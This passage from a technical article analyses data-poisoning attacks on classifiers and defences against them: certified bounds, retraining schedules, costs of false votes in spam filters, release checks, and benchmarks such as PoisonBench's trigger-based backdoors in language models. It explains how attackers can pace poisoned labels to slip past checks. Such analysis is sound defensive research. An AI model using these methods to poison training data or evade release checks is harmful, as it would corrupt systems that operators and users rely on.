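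Finding k* in a two-class problem then takes only sorting and adding. Suppose that in a nearest-neighbour vote where closer neighbours count for more, five examples contribute 4, 3, 2, 2 and −1 towards the winning class, a total of 10. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. Flipping the label with the largest contribution lowers the total to 2, and flipping the next largest lowers it to −4, which changes the prediction, so k* is 2. A similar calculation works for more than two classes.

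On CIFAR-10, some test predictions from a single model trained on all the data were certified against up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels. Levine and Feizi's largest ensemble cannot certify a prediction against more than 500 flips.

The same work shows how loose a partition certificate can be. Levine and Feizi's formula assumes that one poisoned label is always enough to change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculated a lower limit on the number of flips needed to change each model's vote, then combined these limits. For an ensemble of ten heavily regularised models (trained to limit the influence of any one example) on CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 219 flips, whereas the older formula could give at most 5.

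With 1,000 models instead of ten, the median fell to 173, so splitting the data further weakened the guarantee. In these comparisons, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than ensembles of the same kind of model. But for lightly regularised models, splitting the data into more parts strengthened the guarantee, because a few flipped labels could change any single model.

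These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a real network they are approximate, though the approximation improves as the network gets wider. The CIFAR-10 network also had only one hidden layer with no non-linear step, and its inputs were features that another network had learned without labels. This made it closer to a linear classifier than to the deep networks that large services use.

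### Ranking classifiers by their bounds

A certificate can prove that classifier A is harder to poison than classifier B only if A's certified bound is at least as large as the smallest known attack on B. If A has a certificate of 50 flips and 40 flips are enough to change B's prediction, A is more robust on that target. If B's only known attack takes 300 flips, we can't tell which is more robust, even if B's certificate is just 5, because a low certificate may reflect a weak proof. The ten-model ensemble's certificate rose from at most 5 to 219 when the proof improved, although the classifier stayed the same.

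Sabanayagam and colleagues also point out that inexact certificates are tighter for some models than for others. Ranking models by their certificates may therefore partly measure how easily each model fits the proof.

Many certificates also describe a different classifier from the one an operator uses. An operator who runs one random forest learns little about it from a certificate for a vote among 1,000 forests, each trained on a thousandth of the data. Partitioning works with any deterministic classifier family, but using it to compare families favours those that learn well from few examples. A family that needs a lot of data would do badly in the vote even if a single model trained on the full set were hard to poison. Mohgaonkar and colleagues list certificates designed for decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and naive Bayes, which avoid this problem by analysing the model directly.

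Published figures are also comparable only when they use the same definitions. Levine and Feizi take their median over all test images, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues take theirs over correctly classified ones, which gives a higher number for the same model. All of these bounds assume a single round of training on a fixed set of labels, so they don't apply directly to a continuously updated filter.

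## How repeated retraining and vote filters change the cost

Most of the figures so far are for a single round of training. An operator who learns from votes retrains the classifier repeatedly, which lets the attacker adapt. After each release, a spammer can send mail to his own accounts, see which folder it lands in, and cast more false votes if the filter still catches it. But he also has to keep casting false votes, because later honest votes can undo the effect of his earlier ones.

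The classifier also affects which items get votes. Suppose a group sends 10,000 spam messages a day, and honest users report 5% of those that reach an inbox. If the filter passes 15%, users see 1,500 and report 75. If false votes raise the pass rate to 45%, users see 4,500 and report 225. Keeping the classifier skewed may therefore take more false votes than skewing it in the first place. The reverse may be true of weaponization, because once good mail starts going to junk folders, fewer people see it and correct the mistake.

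### What three retraining schedules cost the attacker

Suppose a service collects 100,000 labels a month, including any false ones, and an attacker wants to keep false labels at 1% of its training data for a year. If the operator trains on a sliding window of the latest 100,000 labels, the attacker has to supply 1,000 false labels every month because the old ones expire. That comes to 12,000 over the year, so counting the false labels in a single training set understates the effort required.

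An operator who trains on all past data might start the year with 1.2 million labels. If the operator instead updates the model continuously, each new label shifts it slightly, and older labels gradually lose influence. The table is based on the assumption that a label's influence falls to 37% of its original level after a month.

| Schedule | False labels, first month | Each later month | Total for the year | Share left a month after stopping |
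|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-month window | 1,000 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 0 |
| All past data | 13,000 | 1,000 | 24,000 | 0.96% |
| Continuous updates | 1,580 | 1,000 | 12,580 | 0.37% |

The attacker would need 1,580 votes when spreading them evenly over the month, but only about 1,000 when casting them all on the last day.

Keeping all past data means an attacker needs the most false labels to start this attack, but it also makes the damage last longest. If success depends on the number of false labels rather than their share of the data, keeping everything no longer makes the attack harder to start. An attacker who needs 250 false labels on content that honest users never vote on has to supply them once if the operator keeps all data, but every month if the operator trains only on the last month's data.

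The attacker can reuse accounts from one window to the next, so labour soon becomes the larger expense. If half the votes survive filtering and the operator counts only five per account, producing 1,000 labels takes 2,000 votes from 400 accounts. The accounts cost $104 once at the US verification price, while casting the votes at five cents each costs $100 every month.

A thousand false labels are 1% of a month's data but half of a small update that uses 2,000 labels. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) points out that most standard defences, such as removing outliers, assume that only a small fraction of the data is poisoned, so they are poorly suited to small updates.

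### How far steady poisoning can move a model

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, calculated how the training window affects a simple detector that learns from unlabelled web traffic. The detector tracks the average of past requests, called the centre, and accepts any request within a fixed radius of it. An attacker who wants an exploit accepted sends harmless requests just inside the radius, on the side nearest the exploit. Each request moves the centre slightly closer to the exploit.

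If the window holds n requests, i attack requests move the centre by i / n radii. If the detector starts with n requests and never discards any, they move it by at most ln(1 + i / n). With n = 1,000, the attacker needs at least this many requests:

| Distance to move the centre | Fixed window | All data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 180 | 198 |
| 1 radius | 1,000 | 1,719 |
| 3 radii | 3,000 | 19,086 |
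| 5 radii | 5,000 | 147,414 |

Keeping all the training data is a strong defence only when the attacker has to move the boundary a long way. The 20 kinds of real exploit that Kloft and Laskov tested lay just 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. At those distances, keeping all the data increases the number of poisoned points the attacker needs by at most 10%.

These numbers assume that the attacker sends all the new traffic. If he sends only a share ν, honest requests keep pulling the centre back, and on average the centre never moves more than ν / (1 − ν) radii, however long he continues. To move it 0.18 radii, he needs a share of about 15%. In a simulation of one such exploit, the attack worked at 16% and failed at 14%. Across the 20 exploits, the share needed ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%.

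By the same calculation, keeping all past data delays the attacker but does not change this ceiling. With a 16% share, he reaches 0.18 radii after about 3.5 windows of traffic, but if the detector keeps everything, he has to wait until about 31 times the original amount of data has arrived.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) also varied which old request the detector drops. The attack still progressed in proportion to the number of requests when the detector dropped the old request most similar to the new one, a rule that seemed promising because it keeps the data varied. A larger window slows the attack, but it also slows the detector's response to legitimate changes in traffic.

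The ceiling depends on honest requests staying the same on average and on the detector accepting all of them. If the detector learns only from requests it accepts, moving the centre can exclude some of the honest traffic that would have pulled it back. The formulas do not apply directly to classifiers trained on labels, but the distinction between a one-off burst and a steady share of the data still does.

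### Planning many steps ahead

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat the poisoning of a continuously updated model as a control problem, like steering a vehicle. At each step, the attacker sees the current model and the next training example, and decides how to alter the example. The cost of a step is

λ × (how far the model is from the attacker's goal) + (size of the alteration)

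where λ sets how much the attacker cares about the goal. The best attack minimises the total over all future steps, with each step counting 1% less than the one before.

A greedy attacker minimises only the cost of the current step. Zhang and colleagues compared this attacker with two planners that use past data to anticipate future examples. One plans a sequence of alterations, makes the first and then plans again. The other learns a general strategy by trial and error in simulation. They also included an ideal attacker who knows all future data.

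In a toy problem with 500 steps, the total cost was 3,643 with no attack and 1,256 with the ideal attacker. The greedy attacker lowered the cost only to 3,372, which is 11% of the possible reduction. The planners lowered it to 1,265 and 1,267, more than 99% of the possible reduction.

The greedy attacker also did little better than no attack on ten streams of real data. The planner that recalculated at every step matched the ideal attacker on all seven streams where it looked 80 steps ahead, but did worse on the three where limited computing time let it look only 20 steps ahead.

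The planners made large alterations early to move the model quickly, then small ones to keep it in place. In most of the logistic regression tests, their running cost rose above the no-attack cost during the first 50 or so steps and fell only later. A tester who simulates a greedy attacker or stops the test early could therefore greatly overestimate how hard a model is to poison.

The attacker in these experiments could alter every example, and in the logistic regression tests he changed only the features, not the labels. Someone who can only vote has much less control, so the experiments do not show how many votes an attack would need. Bursztein advises operators to limit and delay what attackers can learn by probing a classifier. This should also make attacks harder to plan, since both planners used the current model at every step. Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker with delayed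 or partial information.

### A bound against attackers who adapt

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, derive a certified bound on a model's average loss, over unlimited time, on the inputs an attacker targets. The attacker watches every update and chooses each poisoned example in response. Each arriving example is poisoned with a fixed probability ε, and the attacker can give a poisoned example any features and label within set limits.

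The proof gives every possible state of the model, θ, a number h(θ). If θ′ is the state after the next update, then

long-run average loss ≤ the largest possible value of: loss(θ) + expected h(θ′) − h(θ)

If the right-hand side is 0.4, the expected total loss over 1,000 steps is at most 400 plus the difference between the first and last values of h, because the values in between cancel out. Over a long enough run, that difference hardly affects the average loss. Any choice of h gives a valid bound, so Bose and colleagues search for the h that gives the lowest bound. They can do this efficiently for linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss.

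The method was tested on pairs of image classes, with ε between 1% and 5%. Under three kinds of attack, including label flips, the losses always stayed below the certified bounds. The loss from the worst possible attack must lie between the highest loss observed and the certified bound.

The researchers also trained a reward model on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which chatbot answers have scores from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They used a language model to turn each prompt and answer into numerical features, reduced these to 30, and calculated the reward as a weighted sum of them. They tried 25 combinations of learning rate and regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Both the bounds and the simulated attacks showed that a poor combination can leave the model vulnerable. The paper plots the HelpSteer bounds without listing their values, so they are hard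 to compare with other results.

On a two-class task, the bound on hinge loss also limits errors, because every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1. A bound of 0.3 therefore means that the model misclassifies at most 30% of the target inputs on average. This doesn't work for HelpSteer, because the researchers rescaled its scores to run from −1 to 1. An answer with the middle score has a label of 0, so its loss is always 1 and the model learns nothing from it.

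An operator can convert ε into a number of poisoned labels per month. If the bound is acceptable at ε = 1% and the service collects 100,000 labels a month, the bound covers an attacker who supplies about 1,000 of them. But the proof assumes that poisoned examples arrive at random, so it does not cover a spammer who casts all their votes the day before a release. The test was also far simpler than training a chatbot, and Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work.

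*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) gives a bound for a method that adjusts a language model over several rounds of user preferences. To have a substantial chance of changing the final model, an attacker must control a number of votes per round that grows with the square root of the number of users. With 100 times as many users, the attacker needs ten times as many votes per round, which is a tenth of the previous share.

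### Caps and weights for each user

A cap limits how many votes count per account, so an attacker needs more accounts to reach a given k*. Bursztein also suggests giving each user's votes less weight as they cast more. If each vote counts half as much as the one before, no account can contribute more than two full votes. If the nth vote counts 1/n as much as the first, 100 votes count as about five.

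A cap also removes honest votes, which can lower k*. Suppose 200 honest users each cast ten votes on a spam campaign, and 95% of the votes are correct. Under the majority-vote formula, attackers need 1,801 false votes, or 181 accounts with ten votes each. With a cap of five, only 1,000 honest votes count, so attackers need 901 false votes, which again takes 181 accounts. A cap therefore raises the number of accounts attackers need only if they cast more votes per account than honest users do.

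Under a cap on votes per account, honest users who report a lot of spam lose the most influence. The cap does nothing against an attacker with many accounts that each vote once or twice, such as a network of compromised mailboxes. Bursztein notes that rate limits also encourage attackers to buy accounts and IP addresses, and that widespread use of these limits has fuelled the black market in both.

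Operators can also weight votes by each user's record. Cloudmark, an email-security company, describes such a system in *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam*. The system rates a suspect message by the reputations of the people who reported it, then updates those reputations based on how well each person has identified unwanted content. This makes new accounts less useful to an attacker, but it also gives new honest users little say. An attacker could still hijack trusted accounts, or build up a good record by voting correctly on obvious spam.

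### Comparing each new version with an old one

Bursztein recommends a "dark launch", in which the operator runs the new classifier on live traffic alongside the old one without acting on the new one's results. If the two disagree too often, the operator can hold back the release. This limits how far an attacker can move the classifier in one release, so it mainly makes an attack take longer.

Suppose a group needs 1,000 false labels per monthly window to raise its success rate by 30 points, and the operator blocks any release that raises the rate by more than three points over the previous one. If the effect is proportional to the number of false labels, the group can supply 100 in the first month, 200 in the second and so on, reaching its goal after ten months and 5,500 labels. The operator would detect this drift by also comparing each release with a much older one.

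The operator also has to compare verdicts on the right traffic. In the earlier spam example, a 30-point rise for one group changed only 0.6% of all verdicts, which could easily pass for the normal effect of retraining. The comparison also misses a backdoor if its trigger never appears in the traffic. For honest users, the main drawback is delay. A sudden wave of new spam should change many verdicts, so the check may hold up the release that would stop it.

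Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied an automatic version of this check. A large change between two versions can mean either that the latest data is poisoned or that clean data is repairing earlier damage. Their method compares the two most recent updates with each other in a way that removes the influence of everything before them. If the resulting score jumps well above its recent average, the system discards both updates.

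They split two image datasets into 100 updates each and poisoned ten at random. The method caught every attack on both datasets. On one, the undefended model's accuracy stayed so stable that it gave no sign of the poisoning. But whenever the method raises an alarm, it discards two updates, including any honest labels they contain, even if only one is poisoned.

For linear regression models, the lasting error from K poisoned updates out of T provably shrinks in proportion to K² / T, so a few attacks matter less as updates accumulate. But if the attacker poisons a constant share of updates and shifts the data in a consistent direction, no method of the kind studied can guarantee that the model converges to the right answer, because the poison looks just like a genuine change in the data. Discarding suspicious updates doesn't help either, because an attacker who triggers enough alarms can stop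 the model from learning at all.

### A fixed test that every version must pass

Bursztein's other release check is a "golden dataset", a curated set of attacks and normal content that a new classifier must label correctly before launch. With this check, k* becomes the smallest poison count that reaches the attacker's goal while the classifier still passes the test. For an indiscriminate attack, there may be no such count, because the test measures the damage the attacker wants to cause.

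A targeted attack can easily pass if the set contains nothing similar to its target. By the paired-test formula given earlier, reliably detecting a 30-point rise in one group's success rate takes about 26 of that group's messages, if no verdicts change in the other direction. Covering 10,000 senders this way would take 260,000 carefully labelled messages. The set also needs regular updates, because if honest users change their minds about what counts as spam, an outdated test will block the versions that reflect their new views.

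Kloft and Laskov analyse a related safeguard, which stops the detector from learning when its false alarm rate gets too high. Dragging the centre towards an exploit eventually pushes normal requests outside the radius, so a limit on false alarms also limits how far the attacker can move the centre. A spammer who votes "not spam" would not trigger this safeguard, because his votes reduce false alarms.

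### Finding accounts that vote together

Clustering looks for groups of accounts with unusually similar voting patterns. Discarding their votes lowers the survival rate, and banning the accounts forces the attacker to replace them.

In their webmail study, Ramachandran and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.17% and describe their method as nearly ten times more effective than existing clustering methods at finding bots that send spam. The number of honest users affected depends on how they defined that rate. If it is the share of honest accounts flagged, a provider with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly discard the votes of 170,000 people. If it is the share of flagged accounts that were honest, the method was wrong about roughly 1,900 of the 1.1 million accounts it flagged. Subscribers to the same newsletter may be especially likely to be wrongly flagged, because they have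 an honest reason to vote alike.

The number of accounts flagged isn't enough to calculate the survival rate, which also depends on how many vote-gaming accounts the method missed. Clustering is likely to miss accounts that rarely vote on the same senders, or that hide their false votes among many ordinary ones. Both tactics require the attacker to use more accounts or cast more votes.

Caps and clustering can reinforce each other, because a cap forces the attacker to spread votes over more accounts, and these become easier to group if they all support the same sender. Measuring each defence separately would miss this effect. As with the admission check on molecular data, the simulation needs to assume that the attacker knows about both defences.

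## A common protocol for comparing classifiers

Comparing poisoning results from different studies rarely shows which classifier is harder to skew, because the studies usually differ in their attacks, data, training set sizes and measures of success. Researchers have built several tools for fairer comparisons. Some measure the effects of poisoning under fixed conditions, while others calculate a risk score from answers to a questionnaire.

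### Testing at increasing strengths of attack

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, advise designers to simulate attacks before deploying a classifier. The tester first states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Knowledge covers the training data, the features, the type of model, its trained parameters and any feedback it gives. Capability covers how many examples of each class the attacker controls and which of their features the attacker can change. The tester then works out the best attack under these assumptions and runs it at increasing strength, which in a poisoning test means adding more poisoned examples. *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls the resulting plot of performance against attack strength a "security evaluation curve".

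In one example from Biggio and colleagues, a detector learns what normal web traffic looks like from 20,000 network packets and raises an alarm at anything unusual. The attacker slips in packets that resemble real intrusions, and the detector learns from them as if they were normal. The designer chooses a setting, γ, that controls how closely the model follows individual training examples. On clean data, a γ of 0.5 worked slightly better than 0.01. Once poison made up about 1% of the training data, 0.01 worked better, and its performance hardly fell until the poison fraction passed 30%.

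Both versions were SVMs, so a single setting can matter as much as the choice of classifier family. A designer who tested only on clean data would have picked the version more vulnerable to poisoning. However, the test favored the attacker because the poisoned packets had exactly the same features as the intrusions in the test set.

### Benchmarks for images and language models

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, built a benchmark for attacks that slightly alter training images without changing their labels. They first repeated four published attacks in settings close to the originals, with success rates of 69% to 92%, and then changed one condition at a time. When the victim model also trained on randomly flipped and cropped copies of its images, as is routine, one attack's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%.

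They also varied the size of the training set while keeping the poison fraction at 1%, and found no consistent trend across the attacks. They concluded that the percentage of poisoned data is not useful for comparing attacks tested on datasets of different sizes.

The benchmark gives every attack the same data, the same limit on changes to each image and the same randomly chosen targets, but Schwarzschild and colleagues still could not easily rank the attacks. When the attacker had full knowledge of part of the victim's network, the "feature collision" attack succeeded 22% of the time on one dataset and the "convex polytope" attack 33%. On another dataset, the rates were 49% and 14%. With 100 trials per test, the first gap could be due to chance, but the second is too large for that. The benchmark compares attacks on a few neural networks, so it does not rank classifier families, and it does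 not include false labels.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compare models instead. They planted backdoors in 22 language models by poisoning preference data. In one test, the attacker rewrote the preferred answers in 3% of the pairs to mention a chosen brand or political subject. In the other, the attacker swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of the pairs to make the model less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions. The second test is closer to false voting, but in both tests the attacker added a trigger to the prompts.

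For the first test, attack success is the rate at which the poisoned model mentions the subject when the trigger is present, minus the clean model's rate. On average over four subjects, it ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. But the order of the models depended heavily on the subject:

| Model | Attack success, "Tesla" | Attack success, "Trump" |
|---|---|---|
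| Llama-2-7B | 4.3 points | 95.9 points |
| Qwen-1.5-4B | 58.9 | 7.3 |

The trigger mattered just as much. Using an unusual word as the trigger instead of a common question raised the attack's success on Llama-3-8B from 5.6 to 96.6 points. Yi-1.5-9B, the least vulnerable model in the first test, was the ninth most vulnerable in the second.

Researchers still use PoisonBench's training pipeline, which *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* adapted in 2026. PoisonBench's main comparisons fix the poison fraction and use one training set size for each test, so they can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of the fraction. Khan and Abusaqer compared three classifier families under one protocol, but they used one training set size and one seed, and random flips were their only label attack.

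### Questionnaires and expert ratings

The security organisation OWASP (2023) lists "model skewing" eighth in its *Machine Learning Security Top 10*. In its example, someone who wants a loan sends a bank's model false feedback indicating that the bank approved high-risk applicants in the past. OWASP rates the attack 5 for exploitability (easy) and 2 for detectability (hard to notice). It also rates the "technical" impact 5, but explains that the manipulation is technically complex. This describes the attacker's difficulty instead of the harm, and it fits badly with the "easy" rating.

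The list also rates data poisoning in general only 3 for exploitability, although false feedback is one way to poison data. OWASP warns that the ratings are only a sample based on the example and that the real risk depends on the system. OWASP still marks the list as a draft on its project page.

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, calculate a risk score from 0 to 10 for each kind of attack on a system. In simplified form, the score is

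risk = 10 × feasibility × published success rate × impact

Feasibility and impact come from the system owner's answers to a questionnaire, each scaled from 0 to 1. The success rates come from research papers and were collected by a language model. The researchers checked 50 of its records by hand and found an average accuracy of 0.8. The published formula for impact is probably misprinted, because it gives lower values for more severe harm, which contradicts the paper's description.

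One of the six systems they assessed scores product reviews for an online shop, and the attacker poses as a buyer. Two kinds of disguised review ranked highest among the attacks, with scores of 5.984 and 5.593. No poisoning attack was in the top five. That may be right if the shop doesn't retrain on new reviews, but the published description doesn't include that detail.

Three experts gave FRAME's rankings an average accuracy rating of 9 out of 10 across the six systems. They had already seen the rankings, so their agreement shows that the results looked reasonable to them, but not that they would have reached the same results independently.

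Expert ratings can help an operator decide which attacks to test first, but they can't show which classifier is harder to poison. A 5 for exploitability doesn't correspond to any number of false votes, and nobody can check it by retraining a classifier. FRAME uses measured success rates, but it averages them across studies with different attacks and data, then multiplies the averages by people's judgements. It gives scores to three decimal places, which doesn't indicate how accurate they are.

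### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is a proposal that combines parts of these methods. No published study seems to have carried out all of it.

1. Fix the attacker's aim and powers. The tester states which decisions the attacker wants to change, whether the attacker can flip labels or insert examples, and what the attacker knows. Model skewing and feedback weaponization need separate tests.

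2. Cross classifier family with training set size and poison count. For example, the tester could train every family on 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 labels, with the same series of poison counts, including zero, at each size. The whole series should run twice. In one version, messages like the attacker's grow in proportion to the data, and in the other their number stays fixed while unrelated messages are added.

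3. Match clean accuracy where possible, and report it in any case. In a spam filter, the tester can set each classifier's cut-off so that the clean version blocks the same share of good mail, such as 0.5%. Deliberately weakening the better classifier to equalise accuracy would change the thing being tested.

4. Run both random flips and the strongest known chosen flips. An attack designed for one model may fail on another. In the image benchmark, three attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time against network designs other than the one the attacker had used to prepare them. The tester should therefore adapt each attack to each family where possible.

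5. Repeat over seeds. Each repeat uses a new seed, a new draw of training data and new targets, but all families share the same draws. If a share p of n repeats succeed, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n). At a success rate of 50%, this is 5 points with 100 repeats and 9 points with 30.

6. Report the whole dose-response curve, k* and the half-effect dose (ED50), with both doses given as a count and as a fraction of the training set. Where a certified bound exists, it belongs next to k*.

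With five families, three sizes, seven poison counts besides zero, two attacks and 100 repeats, one version of the series takes 22,500 training runs. One way to reduce that number is to use a few runs at widely spaced doses to find roughly where each curve rises, then concentrate the repeats there. Ten repeats per dose would need 2,250 runs. Each success rate would then have a standard error of up to 16 points, but a curve fitted to all the doses would be more precise than any single rate.

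The tester also needs to check the labels before adding any poison. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, the preference dataset that PoisonBench used for its label swaps. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### Fitting a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve shows how an effect grows with the amount that causes it. Pharmacologists use such curves for drugs, and one common form also suits poisoned labels:

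M(k) = M₀ + (M_max − M₀) × k^h / (k^h + ED50^h)

M(k) is the value of the chosen measure with k poisoned labels, M₀ is its value on clean data, and M_max is the level at which it flattens out. When k equals the ED50, the fraction on the right is one half. The number h sets the steepness of the curve. Going from 10% to 90% of the full effect takes 81 times as many poisoned labels if h is 1, but only three times as many if h is 4.

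Suppose a filter passes 15% of a group's spam when clean and at most 95% when poisoned. The half-effect level is 55%. If the ED50 is 90 labels and h is 2, the filter reaches a threshold of 45% at about 70 labels, which is k*. Changing the threshold would change k* but not the ED50.

The ED50 can mislead when two classifiers have different maximum effects. Suppose filter A never passes more than 25% of the group's spam and has an ED50 of 50 labels, while filter B can pass up to 95% and has an ED50 of 200. Filter A's lower ED50 makes it look easier to poison, even though poisoning can get far more spam through filter B. The tester should therefore report M_max as well. If the highest dose tested doesn't reach half of the full effect, the tester should report the ED50 as greater than that dose, because any specific value would be a guess.

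Wu used a similar S-shaped curve for the two reward models discussed earlier, whose half-effect doses were 16.3% of labels (standard error 0.4 percentage points) and 32.6% (standard error 3.2 points). The second estimate was less certain partly because it came from three seeds instead of five.

The choice of curve matters too. Fu and colleagues varied the poison fraction, r, from 0.01% to 5% and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of how often a model mentioned the attacker's subject. For Llama-3-8B and "Tesla", the result was

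log(frequency) = 143.37 × r − 7.41

With natural logarithms, this gives a frequency of 0.06% without poison, 0.25% at a poison fraction of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. For this target, the formula implies that the first 1% of poison has very little effect and that most of the rise comes after 3%. Fu and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from their formula, that even a minimal amount of poison can greatly change a model.

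A straight line on this scale also has no upper limit, so for the same model and "Trump", the fitted formula gives an impossible frequency of 189% at a poison fraction of 3%. A curve that flattens out avoids this problem.

### How the dose grows with the training set

To test whether the count or the fraction matters, the tester estimates the ED50 at several training set sizes and fits

ED50 = C × N^α

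where C is a constant. The exponent α shows how quickly the required number of poisoned labels grows. With two sizes, N₁ and N₂, it is

α = log(ED50 at N₂ / ED50 at N₁) / log(N₂ / N₁)

An α near 1 means that the fraction matters, and an α near 0 means that the count does. The table uses invented data:

| ED50 at N = 10,000 | ED50 at N = 1,000,000 | α |
|---|---|---|
| 90 (0.9%) | 9,000 (0.9%) | 1 |
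| 90 (0.9%) | 900 (0.09%) | 0.5 |
| 90 (0.9%) | 110 (0.011%) | 0.04 |

In the last row, for example, log(110 / 90) / log(100) is about 0.04. The same calculation works with k*. In the GPT-3.5 experiment described earlier, 100 times as much data raised the number of poisoned examples needed by about 17%, which gives an α of 0.03.

The training set sizes should span a wide range. If each ED50 has a standard error of 20%, a hundredfold range of N gives α a standard error of about 0.06, small enough to distinguish α = 0 from α = 1 easily. If N only doubles, the standard error is about 0.41, which makes the estimate almost useless.

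Checking whether one exponent describes the whole range requires at least three sizes. Suppose the ED50 is 90 at N = 10,000, 95 at 100,000 and 900 at 1,000,000. The average α is 0.5, but α is near 0 over the first tenfold increase and near 1 over the second. An operator with 100,000 labels who assumed an α of 0.5 would underestimate how much the next tenfold increase in data would help.

The exponent α depends on both the classifier and how its data grows. For the majority-vote classifier described earlier, α is 1 if the number of messages like the attacker's grows in proportion to the data and 0 if that number stays fixed. The protocol calls for both versions because a tester who ran only one could mistake a property of the data for a property of the classifier family.

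### Can the results support a ranking?

These invented results for two spam filters, each trained on 100,000 labels, show the difficulty:

| Measure | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.5% | 97.9% |
| Group's spam passed, clean filter | 15% | 20% |
| Group's spam passed, maximum under chosen flips | 95% | 90% |
| ED50, random flips | 24,000 (24%) | 9,000 (9%) |
| ED50, chosen flips | 40 (0.04%) | 300 (0.3%) |
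| k* for passing 45%, chosen flips | 31 (0.031%) | 224 (0.224%) |
| α, chosen flips | 0.04 | 1 |

Filter A tolerates random flips better, so it may suit an operator who mostly worries about careless users. Filter B is harder for a skilled attacker to skew at this size. But the exponents imply that this order would reverse at 10,000 labels, where the ED50 for chosen flips would be about 36 for A and 30 for B. At 1,000,000 labels, it would be about 44 for A and 3,000 for B.

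Real rankings also reverse. The random forest held up best in one study of random label flips but failed almost completely against single mislabelled copies of a target. A protocol can show which conditions cause such reversals, but it can't remove them. A tester should claim that one classifier is harder to poison than another only for the attacks and attack sizes tested, unless a proof covers other cases.

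Uneven research on attacks is a harder problem. Researchers have studied how an attacker would choose which labels to flip against SVMs since at least 2011, and less studied classifiers may look robust only because nobody has designed a good attack on them. Trying every known attack on every classifier family reduces this bias, and a certified bound can sometimes show whether a classifier is actually robust.

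Tuning can favour one family too. A tester who knows neural networks well may spend weeks on their settings and leave the random forest at its defaults. Giving each family the same number of tuning attempts helps, but the tuning goal also matters. In the intrusion detector that Biggio and colleagues tested, tuning for clean performance selected the setting that failed at about 1% poison. Testers could therefore compare two versions of each family, one tuned for clean accuracy and one tuned to withstand the attack. The final test would need fresh attack data, since the version tuned to withstand the attack would otherwise have an unfair advantage.

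Some classifiers, like the quantum-computing intrusion detector described earlier, fail suddenly between two tested doses. A steep curve can describe such a jump, but if no tested dose falls within it, its exact position is unknown, and the tester should report the last dose before the jump and the first one after it. Averaging can also hide jumps. If ten training runs each go from 0% to 100% success at a different dose between 50 and 150 labels, their average rises gradually even though no single run does. Plotting every run shows the jumps. If more poison sometimes reduces the effect, the formula doesn't fit, and the raw results are more useful than an ED50.

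Combining everything into one score loses information. PoisonBench, for example, multiplies attack success by a "stealth score", which is high when the poisoned model behaves like the clean one if the trigger is absent. An attack with 50% success and perfect stealth gets the same overall score as one with 62.5% success and 80% stealth, but an operator is much less likely to notice the first. Averaging over targets loses information too. Llama-3.1-8B had an average attack success of 18.4 points in the first PoisonBench test, but the results for individual subjects ranged from 0.8 to 47.0.

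A single score for a spam filter would also have to weigh missed spam against blocked good mail. A hospital that must not lose a patient's message and a shop overrun by scams would choose different weights, and could reasonably rank the same two filters in opposite orders.
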